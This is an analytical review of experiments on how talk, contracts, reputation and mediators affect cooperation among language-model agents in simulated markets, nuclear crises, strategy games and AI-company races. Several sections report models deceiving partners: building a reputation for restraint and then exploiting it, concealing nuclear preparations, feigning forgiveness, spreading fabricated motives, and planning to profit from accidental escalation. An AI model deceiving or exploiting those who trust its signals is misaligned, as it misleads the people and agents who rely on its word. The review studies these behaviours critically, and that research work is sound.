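The talk-only market doesn't isolate the effect of talk, because its agents met the same neighbours repeatedly and could see each partner's record. Each condition also ran only once. In a later test with mediators, honest agents earned 14% more when agents instructed to sabotage the market replaced the simple cheats, which suggests that chance differences between runs can be large. The 7% gap between contracts and talk may therefore be due to chance, but the poor results for punishment are harder to explain that way.

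### What a blackout would remove

Each mechanism depends on something that the agents can't create just by talking.

| | What it needs | What a blackout between agents removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | The same partners, visible actions, no known last round | Little, if actions stay visible |
| Reputation | Lasting identities and records that reach strangers | The records, if they travel as messages |
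| Mediator | A trusted program with a known rule and the power to act | The chance to agree on a rule |
| Contract | An enforcer that sees actions and can move payoffs | The chance to agree on terms |
| Sanctions | Visible breaches and agents willing to pay for punishment | Warnings to agents that did not see the breach |

Once both agents have signed the contract in the example, neither needs to hear from the other, because cooperating is better whatever the other does. The enforcer still has to see what they did, so a contract is more vulnerable to fog of war than to a blackout. For a safety commitment, someone must be able to verify what developers are doing. If one agent's message to a good mediator is lost, the mediator sees only the other agent delegating and defects on that agent's behalf. Cooperation fails, but the agent that delegated avoids the worst outcome.

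Reputation is the most vulnerable of the three to a blackout. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which an agent can give up c to provide another agent with a larger benefit b. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets twice. Suppose everyone gives only to agents that have never refused to give, and each agent values the next round at γ times the present one. An agent that gives now loses c, receives b in the next round, and then repeats this two-round cycle. Giving is worthwhile if γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. If c is 1 and b is 5, γ needs to be only 0.2 or higher.

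This works only if future partners learn about a refusal. Zhu and colleagues prove that if only the two agents involved know what happened, refusing every time is the only equilibrium, however much agents care about the future. A public message from the recipient can restore the cooperative equilibrium if recipients report truthfully. So messages can't enforce a promise, but they can discourage agents from breaking one by informing future partners.

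Their experiments support the same conclusion. Cooperation improved when recipients could broadcast a judgement of each giver, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Without these messages, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never gave anything, and GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time.

But an open channel can carry false accusations. In the most damaging attack on Ng and Shen's mediated market, hostile agents sent private messages that cited real trades but made up motives for them, such as a partner saving its best offers for another agent. Honest agents could check the trades but not the motives. In the first 50 rounds of the attack, they traded with each other 28.5% less than they had when the simple cheats were in the market.

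## A simulated nuclear crisis where signals and actions can differ

No court or mediator can hold rival nuclear powers to their word, so each has to judge the other by its record. Payne (2026) put language models in this position in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear states over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, every model announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

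Actions roughly matched signals about two-thirds of the time, and no crisis ended in a concession. But every game included signals, so the study can show how models use them but not what effect they have. Chupilkin's security dilemma experiment is better evidence on the effect of communication because it compared games with and without messages. Payne's design later inspired the next case, a simulated race between AI companies.

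### What happens in a turn

Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. One state had more nuclear warheads and the other a much larger army.

In each turn, a model assesses the situation, including how credible its rival is, and forecasts the rival's next action. It then writes a public signal and privately chooses an action from a ladder of 30 options. The ladder runs from complete surrender (−95) to strategic nuclear war (1000), with returning all forces to their starting positions at 0 and limited nuclear use at 450. The models see a description of each option but not its number.

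Both actions take effect at the same time. The side whose action is higher on the ladder gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins the game. The next prompt shows each model its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns. If the rival took a nuclear-level action far beyond its signal, the record of that lasts longer, losing about 15% of its weight each turn, so about a fifth of the weight remains after ten turns.

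Each model sees the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action the signal was about, so a false signal can't mislead anyone about that action. It can still add to a record that misleads the other model about later turns, and a threat can still affect what that model does next.

### How often signals matched actions

| | Matched signal | Went further | Stopped short | Rivals' ratings of "highly credible" |
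| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% |

Payne breaks the figures down by level of escalation only for Claude. When Claude's action was below 200 on the ladder, it matched its signal 84% of the time and went further 3% of the time. Between 200 and 500, it matched 27% of the time and went further 70% of the time. Above 500, it matched 40% of the time and went further 60% of the time. Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it when the stakes rose.

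The measure may produce part of this pattern. An action counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal. Near the bottom of the ladder, the options are about 10 points apart, so a model that signalled comprehensive sanctions (30) and then sent in ground troops (70) would count as a match. From nuclear signalling (125) upwards, neighbouring options are 50 to 150 points apart, so an action one step from the signal usually counts as a mismatch.

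The breakdown also sorts turns by the action Claude took. Most possible signals are milder than an extreme action, so even a model that picked signals and actions at random would seem to exceed its signals when it took extreme actions. A rival would instead want to know how often a mild signal came with a harsh action.

Claude's overall rates and the breakdown also imply that only about 12 of Claude's roughly 190 actions were above 500, so the 60% represents about seven actions.

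### Building a reputation and using it

Claude's private reasoning is better evidence that it exploited its reputation on purpose. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes a turn in which Claude expected its rival to count on its continued restraint and wrote that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". Rivals still rated Claude highly credible about as often as GPT-5.2, whose actions seldom went further than it had signalled.

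Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one, and its average action rose from 78 to 200. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it was losing to Gemini. On turn 17, its signal and action were both 175. On turn 18, it signalled 350 but did only 80. Gemini noted the gap and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign on turn 19.

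On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose 725, the level it had signalled, and an accident built into the simulation raised the action to 1000. Gemini had not expected the strike because GPT-5.2 had not carried out earlier threats. Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for restraint, but the reasons Payne quotes for the strike concern the deadline and lost territory, not a plan to exploit Gemini's expectations.

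The deadline's effect fits the theory of games with a known end, since a rival can't retaliate after the last turn, but the evidence for it is limited. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least as uneven as none of four and six of eight would still occur about 6% of the time. The deadline games also used more alarming scenarios, including one in which the prompt said that hesitating meant annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenarios.

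### Why nobody gave way

The ladder includes eight concessions, ranging from a symbolic one to complete surrender. No model picked any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they chose 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming, and suggests that models may learn to escalate but not to capitulate, or may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

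The game's rules are a simpler explanation. A side that acts lower on the escalation ladder than its rival loses territory, and the two sides cannot end the game by agreement. It ends when one side wins enough territory or surrenders, when both launch strategic nuclear war, or when time runs out. Whether the models ever backed down also depends on how their actions are labelled, since many people would call pulling all forces back to their pre-crisis positions a withdrawal. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, which is about as peaceful as the rules allow.

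Payne also reports that threats rarely worked. After 285 conditional threats, the rival stepped down on the next turn 27% of the time. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats, so the figure mostly reflects how rivals responded to a model that often failed to follow through. Without the rate at which rivals stepped down when no threat was made, the figure also can't show whether threats made stepping down more or less likely. Running the same crises without signals would show whether signals reduced or increased escalation, and delivering signals before actions would show whether timing matters.

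### Accidents that look like betrayals

An action at 125 or above could also escalate by accident. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation, and an accident moved the action up by one to three steps. Only the affected model received notice of the accident. Its rival saw an action that exceeded the signal, as it would after a deliberate betrayal.

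Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The prompt invited models to consider telling their rival about an accident, but none ever said that an escalation was unintended. Some planned to benefit from the accident. Gemini wrote that one had made it look more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances.

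Admitting an accident might not have helped. A state that had escalated on purpose could just as easily claim an accident, and would have the same reason to, so a rival might sensibly ignore the claim. Still, there was about one accident for every six or seven nuclear-level actions, so a rival that always assumed intent would often be wrong.

The accidents also make the figures on honesty harder to interpret. Payne's account of turn 19 lists GPT-5.2's action as 1000, the value after the accident, rather than the 725 it chose. If the match rates also use the values after accidents, many of the apparent betrayals may be accidents. The rates imply that the three models exceeded their signals about 105 times in total, and accidents could explain up to 46 of those.

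An essay titled *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the accidents always escalate and that Payne's totals include them. Three games reached strategic nuclear war, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it. Payne says this clearly, but also writes that GPT "proved willing to reach 1000", in contrast to Claude. The essay is right that this comparison is unfair. Press coverage made it worse, with Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* describing the accidents as actions that the models chose.

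The essay also disputes the finding that drew the most attention, that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. It points out that using these weapons, or doing anything more severe, accounted for at most 11% of any model's actions. The share of games seems the better measure of danger, because a single use would be a catastrophe. But the 95% figure may also include accidents, since a nuclear strike (450) is one step up from a nuclear threat (350).

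### Constant talk and few deals in the fog

Payne's models could see each other's past actions, but *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) hid much more from its players. Fifteen models played 54 two-player matches on a small map, in which each side tried to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. A player could see enemy units only when they were close enough to its own units or buildings. The bomb required a silo, 25 units of uranium and the location of the enemy base, and neither side could see the other's uranium.

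The agents sent a message in about nine out of ten turns, for a total of 1,804. They also made 119 formal proposals that would be binding if accepted, but accepted only seven: 3 of 46 ceasefires, 3 of 59 ultimatums and 1 of 14 offers of peace.

Most of these refusals were probably sensible. A win earned 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss nothing, and accepting peace meant a draw. If the match would otherwise have a winner, peace is better for a player only when its chance of winning is below 1/3. Its opponent's chance is then above 2/3, so the opponent should refuse. Two players who judge their chances correctly will never both want peace unless they fear that both will launch at once and lose everything, and simultaneous launches never happened in these matches. Peace would also lower welfare as the game scores it, because the two sides would earn 2 points in total instead of 3.

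The other offers had similar problems. Giving in to an ultimatum earned half a point, so it made sense only for a player with less than a one-in-six chance of winning. A ceasefire stopped conventional attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch, which then required more uranium, so it favoured whoever was closer to having a bomb.

The only peace followed a slightly exaggerated threat. DeepSeek V4 Pro offered GLM 5.2 a draw, claiming to have a working silo and 25 units of uranium when it had 24. GLM, which had 11 units and couldn't check the claim, accepted. Ricci calls this the only case where communication deterred an attack. The draw was a good deal for GLM, but an odd offer from DeepSeek, which was one unit short of a bomb and a likely win.

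Agents also rarely disclosed their nuclear preparations, mentioning anything nuclear in only 14% of the turns in which they built a silo. They announced tanks in 41% of the turns in which they built them. Ricci says this is consistent with concealment, but that the agents may just have forgotten to mention the silo. Losers made threats or boasts in 28% of their late messages, which he calls genuine deception. But winners did so in 27% of theirs. An agent about to lose to a secret bomb also had no way of knowing that, so if it thought it could still win, its boasts weren't lies.

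The fog clearly confused the agents. About 58% of their 295 illegal actions came from mistaken beliefs about the hidden board, such as giving orders to a unit that no longer existed. Whether the fog also prevented deals is less clear, because every match had fog and the scoring would discourage peace even if both sides could see everything.

### Alliances among four players

In a game with more than two players, two of them can both gain from a deal at the others' expense. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a four-player game based on Risk. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions of the map. There are only two such pairs, so any two players either want the same regions or don't compete for any.

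Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages. Deals aren't binding. Players see only the territories they own or border, and only the actions they take or are targeted by. A betrayed player's neighbours may therefore not learn of the betrayal unless someone tells them.

The agents reached a deal in 94% of their negotiations. In one game, the Yellow player hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it, accepted its help for several more turns, then turned on it and won.

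Differences in setup could explain the contrast with Ricci's 6%, so it doesn't show that these agents were more trusting. A deal here could be as small as sharing information, and an agent could break it without a direct penalty. The prompt also encouraged alliances and used the name "collude" for the tool that started a conversation, while Ricci's agents had instructions to destroy the enemy base.

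O'Neill and colleagues then changed one agent at a time and replayed 162 starting positions.

| The changed agent | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 22.2% |
| Can't negotiate | 12.3% |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

An agent's wins fell by nearly half when it lost the channel. As with the silent agents in Diplomacy, this shows that an agent is at a disadvantage when it can't talk, but not that talking benefits the group. Only one player can win, so if all four lost the channel, their average win rate would stay about the same.

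Judging by its private reasoning, the agent told to deceive did so in 83% of its negotiations, up from 21% before the instruction. It still kept 62% of its agreements, compared with 71% before. This much deception helped the agent, but its opponents hadn't been told to deceive, and a bad reputation couldn't carry over from one game to the next. Neither condition is likely to hold for rival AI developers, who deal with each other for years.

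People who played against three agents closed fewer deals (83.5%) and promised much less support. They won 41.5% of their games, about as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro did from the same positions. People kept 65% of their agreements, compared with 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 70% for the agents as a whole. O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable partners than the agents, but this holds only against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five-point gap between people and the agents as a whole could easily be chance.

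### Role-play, framing and a small sample

Payne's models may have been playing the roles they were given. The prompt described one state's leader as unpredictable, with an "intuitive with bravado" style of decision-making. Gemini, playing this leader, used that phrase on the first turn and called the style a tool it used intentionally. Payne treats such remarks as signs that Gemini had adopted the "madman" strategy associated with Richard Nixon, but here Gemini was repeating its prompt.

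Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that three models given the same Cold War setting behaved very differently. This is a good answer to the claim that the role explains the differences between the models, but the setting may still have made all three more aggressive. The models were told that backing down would make allies defect or invite challenges around the world, and in one scenario that survival required "decisive nuclear action".

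League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, give some evidence that goals matter. In their AI wargame, two nuclear powers in a border dispute set their own aims and repeatedly avoided war, even after one side received new tactical weapons. Telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear strikes. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and they say they don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered.

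Wording may also matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), all of Payne's games were in English, and some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. With only six games for each pair of models, spread over several scenarios, Payne can't easily tell a stable tendency from chance.

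Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about human crises. They also think the escalation is unsurprising, because models learn from a literature with much more on threats and resolve than on how to accept defeat. Payne largely agrees on the first point, but argues that the models' behaviour is worth studying in its own right because militaries already use AI for analysis and decision support. The training explanation doesn't make the result less worrying, because if the texts are the cause, the tendency could appear in real use too.

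Payne also concedes that 21 games are too few to establish every finding and that newer models may behave differently. All three models are now out of date. The finding most likely to last is about the game's design, and it is that a rival learns very little from even an honest signal when accidents look exactly like betrayals and nobody can verify an explanation.

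## A simulated race between AI companies and its safety commitments

Payne's crisis game partly inspired a 2026 simulation of the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Four language models play the companies that made them: Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's chat model plays DeepSeek. The simulation's designers report that more communication led to more cooperation, and they propose testing what happens when the companies can deceive one another or lose contact.

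The simulation is weak evidence that talk makes rival developers more careful, an effect that would matter a lot for safety commitments. The theory of races suggests that talk could even do harm if it reveals how close the rivals are.

### Seven actions and no pledge

Each turn is one simulated year, and the test games lasted three turns. A company has computing power, capital and influence, and takes up to two actions a turn. It can buy computing power, speed up its country's infrastructure, invest capital at a 10% return, build its own influence, reduce a competitor's, lobby its government, or publish a narrative that shifts some company's values. All four companies propose their actions at the same time. Each can also send the others up to 500 tokens of messages per turn (roughly 375 words).

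Juries of Claude, GPT and Gemini oversee the game. One jury checks each company's reasoning and proposed actions before the actions take effect. Another gives each company an alignment score for its behaviour that turn and gives the whole world a prosperity score from 0 to 100. A company's overall score combines its alignment score with a formula that favours gathering resources.

None of the seven actions lets a company commit to safety measures such as delaying a model, spending money on safety or inspecting a rival. The sample scenarios also include no AI disaster that these measures could prevent. The closest a company can come to restraint is to buy less computing power or leave a rival's influence alone. The designers list verifiable safety commitments among the features they would like to add.

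### Did talk cause the cooperation?

The designers ran dozens of games and found that prosperity scores were higher when the companies used the channel. They give no averages, margins of error or number of games for this comparison, and say firm conclusions would need more and longer runs.

The main problem is that the channel was always open, so the comparison is between games where the models chose to use it and games where they didn't. Companies that already intended to cooperate may have written more, and additional runs of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

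The designers also varied the scenario and the weights in the overall score. When the alignment score counted for more, the scoring rewarded honest messages and restraint in buying computing power. Messages and good outcomes could therefore be correlated even if no company ever reacted to a message. Suppose messages have no effect and half the games give alignment a high weight. These games have an average prosperity of 70, and 80% of them include messages. The other half average 50, and 20% include messages. Games with messages would then average 66 and games without them 54.

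Honest messages also counted as good behaviour, so a company could raise its alignment score by writing honestly without changing anything else it did. The prosperity score may have the same flaw if the jurors read the messages. One of the designers describes the improvement as "vibe-based alignment", which seems fair.

The companies were always truthful about their actions, so the games can't show whether cooperation would last if they lied. Each game also had only three one-year turns, so if a company made a promise in the first year and broke it in the second, its rivals would have just one year left to respond. A company's values, scored out of 100, could shift by at most 5 points a turn, or 15 points a game, so its starting values largely determined its final ones.

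Claude playing Anthropic could also be more or less cautious than the real company, because it has its own training and no investors or customers to lose or payroll to meet.

The designers included a communication channel partly because of the 96.7% cooperation rate in the four-player stag hunt. Agents in that game had no reason to lie, but companies in a race may well have one.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

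*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. The teams exchange no messages, but the model shows what can go wrong when rivals learn about each other. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precaution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

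A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Two teams race with e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/2. But it also adds a disaster risk of ε to the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The team therefore gains nothing by cutting precautions, and the risk of disaster is zero.

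If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, each sets its precautions at x/2 in equilibrium. If the rival does this, its score is half its capability, so the score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A team that chooses precautions s has a score of x − s and wins with that probability. Its expected payoff is s(x − s), which is highest at s = x/2. Weaker teams take bigger risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its precautions average 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

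If both capabilities are public, the leading team can keep precautions only as large as its lead. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and sets its precautions at 0.5. The other team can then win by cutting its own to just under 0.3, and it prefers any chance of success to letting the leader win. The leader has to cut its precautions in response, and the two keep cutting until the leader is at 0.2 and the other team is at zero.

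| Risk of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities 1.6 and 1.4 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Capabilities 1.6 and 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Public information makes a lopsided race safe and a close race very dangerous. On average, it is more dangerous than private information at the values of e and µ used here, but not at every value. When e and µ are both 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 50% when teams know nothing, 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public. In their model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing.

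This result is about capabilities. Teams in the model can't make promises, see a rival's precautions or respond to them later, so the model doesn't imply that promises or inspections are dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust when teams need an agreement. The same channel can carry a message that might help, such as "we will wait if you do", and one that would do harm in the same race, such as "we are only a month behind you".

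### When disclosure helps

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption. In a race between two states, a state that leads by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 98% of the time when m is 20.

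Public information is then safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut their precautions when they discover they are close. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part in the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb as an example of a race driven by ignorance. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

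It is unclear which kind of race AI developers are in. A developer that expects its models to speed up its own research may believe that a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. It would be dangerous for such a developer to learn that a rival is close.

Information has a different value when rivals can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

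Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race at top speed, and g is one half. If both keep pace with the safety threshold, profits grow by 5% a year without risk. If racing past the threshold brings a constant yearly risk of disaster, both firms prefer both keeping pace once that risk exceeds 5%. Either firm might still race, because a firm that races alone also takes profit from its rival.

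For strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low enough, racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate risk, and pacing is the only equilibrium at high risk. So talk should matter most at intermediate risk, where the firms are in something like a stag hunt and assurances could move them from racing to pacing. At low risk, talk should have little effect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but in this model that description fits only if the companies think the danger to themselves is small.

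Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. This makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing high risk prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, but when they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in.

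The two kinds of model don't really contradict each other. Knowing a rival's position can be harmful when a firm makes a single choice it can't revise, but it is useful when it reveals a broken agreement early enough for others to respond.

### Language models in a race without messages

The company simulation gives no number for how often its models behaved cautiously. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives such numbers for a simpler race, though its agents can't communicate.

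Two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Safe moves a company forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5. A company that chooses Safe earns 1 point if its rival also chooses Safe and 0.6 if its rival chooses Unsafe. A company that chooses Unsafe earns 2.4 points if its rival chooses Safe and 2 if its rival also chooses Unsafe. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two split them if they are tied.

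Only a winning company can suffer a setback, which wipes out all its points. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. If both companies always choose Safe, each expects 59 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects 68 points before accounting for setbacks, and 61, 27 or 7 after, depending on the maximum risk. Both companies therefore do slightly better by always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, but much worse at the two higher levels.

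The incentive to get slightly ahead is strong even at the highest level. In a nine-round race against a company that is always safe, choosing Unsafe once secures the whole prize, with a 10% chance of a setback. This earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. A careful company therefore has to see what its rival is doing and catch up before the race ends.

Most of the models did not respond to risk as this reasoning suggests. The table shows how often five of them chose Unsafe, along with the prediction of an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread.

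| Maximum setback risk | Evolutionary prediction | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 98% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 2% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

GPT-5-nano was careful at every risk level, including the one where two reckless companies do better than two careful ones. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but still chose Unsafe more than half the time when a winner who did so was likely to lose everything. Claude Opus 5 changed its choices much more sharply, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54%, but individual people varied far more than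 copies of any one model did.

How a company reacts to its rival matters more for a conditional promise. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each Unsafe choice from five facts about the race. The rival's previous action carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. These are associations and don't prove that anyone was retaliating. Still, a model whose choices barely depend on what its rival just did would be a poor choice for carrying out a promise like "we will be careful as long as you are".

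Instructions had a very large effect on how the models played. Pham and colleagues tested models with six descriptions of a company executive, from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Each of these models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often under the boldest description than under the most cautious one. In people, risk preference measured before the game had almost no relation to how they played. When a model plays an AI company, a sentence about its character may therefore affect its choices more than anything a rival tells it.

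### Did the models understand the race?

Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether a model can follow a game before interpreting its choices as strategy. They asked Qwen2.5, a small model with 7 billion parameters, questions about the race.

| Type of question | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Payoffs for a single round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Final scores | 53% |
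| Working out the current state from the history | 37% |
| Updating the state after a new round | 22% |
| Expected payoffs | 17% |

This model could recite the rules but often couldn't tell where the race stood, so it couldn't sensibly carry out a commitment that depends on who is ahead. The audit covers only this model, which isn't in the previous table. Much larger models would probably do better, but by Pham and colleagues' standard, we need to test this before interpreting their choices as strategy.

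The way the game was presented also affected play. The Qwen model's Unsafe rate went from 52% to 61% when it was shown a card with the correct payoffs, progress and risk for each possible choice, though the margins of error overlap, so this may be chance. Another test replaced the words for safe and unsafe with the letters P and Q and added various cover stories. Six of the stories changed the model's play when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. The model also failed the comprehension questions for this version, so its choices there are better evidence about the effect of prompts than about its attitude to risk.

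The game also differs from the AI race that people fear. A setback harms only the winner, so an unsafe company risks its own earnings rather than everyone's future. The companies also had no way to make promises, so these games can't show whether a promise would have changed anything.

### A believed promise can cause a crash

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, tested something closer to a promise. They had GPT-5.1 write 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each structured as one of six simple games. In one, an executive at a fictional AI company must decide whether to delay a product to finish its alignment work, while a competitor faces the same decision. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a company does best if it alone rushes and worst if it alone waits.

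Fifteen models each played against a copy of themselves. The pairs reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of all scenarios and in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, where the rate ranged from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Stating the payoffs as numbers made models more selfish on average. Without the story, they chose the selfish action in about 91% of the dilemmas, so the cautious choices depended a good deal on the story.

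In a further experiment with six models, Cobben and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the other party had sent a private message and intended to take the cooperative action. No other agent had written anything, so the experiment measures how a model reacts to an assurance, not what two agents would say to each other.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. The assurance raised the crash rate from 6% to 26%. Telling each model that the other had signed a binding contract to swerve raised it to 38%.

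Going straight was a reasonable choice for each model, because it is the best reply to a driver who is going to swerve. But both models received the same assurance about each other, so both went straight. A more credible promise makes cooperation safer for the listener in a stag hunt, but it makes defection safer in Chicken.

Two developers are playing Chicken if each would most like to race alone but would rather slow down than race together into a disaster. A convincing safety commitment from one to slow down could then encourage the other to speed up. A commitment to slow down only if the other does too avoids this, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

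The most effective intervention was a sentence in the prompt saying that a respected mediator recommends the cooperative action. It raised the share of optimal outcomes by up to 31 percentage points. Unlike the mediator in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, this one cannot act for anyone, so the gain may mostly show that models follow advice in their prompt.

### What a safety commitment needs

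Anthropic revised its safety commitment in February 2026. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, the company had promised to delay models that could pose catastrophic risks. It will now hold back dangerous AI only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

This is close to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team takes less precaution as its lead shrinks. The commitment would also stop applying in a close race, when the risk in that model is greatest. If every developer adopted the same condition, it could bind at most one of them at a time, because only one can be significantly ahead of all the rest. There is a reasonable case for the condition, since a careful developer that waits alone may hand the lead to a careless one, but it does little to reassure rivals.

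For a commitment like this to change what rivals do, four things have to hold.

They must know what the company has promised. This is easy because Anthropic's policy is public, although its terms "dangerous" and "significant lead" are open to interpretation.

They must also believe it. A company that intended to race could publish the same words, because it would give up little by doing so. And since the exception depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, outsiders would find it hard to prove that the company had invoked it in bad faith.

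Rivals then have to be able to see whether the company is complying. If a company hasn't released a model, that doesn't show it is holding one back. It may have nothing to release, or it may be using the model internally to build the next one, the kind of hidden progress that Fudenberg and Koh find so damaging to pacing.

Finally, a breach has to have consequences. Rivals could speed up again, a regulator could impose a fine, or customers could leave.

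Deception and blackouts damage different parts of this. The table assumes that a blackout blocks messages between companies but leaves their public actions visible.

| Requirement | Deception | Blackout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing the promise | Leaves it intact, because the words still arrive | Removes it if the promise has not yet arrived, and prevents later changes from becoming known |
| Believing the promise | Removes it if dishonest companies promise as readily as honest ones | Removes chances to reassure or explain, but not trust that already exists |
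| Seeing compliance | Removes it if companies report on themselves | Removes it if the evidence travels through the blocked channel |
| Responding to a breach | Delays it, or directs it at the wrong company | Stops rivals from coordinating a response, but each can still act alone |

Independent inspection protects against much of the damage in both columns, because an inspector doesn't have to rely on what a company says and can report through another route. But inspectors can verify only what a company is doing now, not what it will do once its lead disappears.

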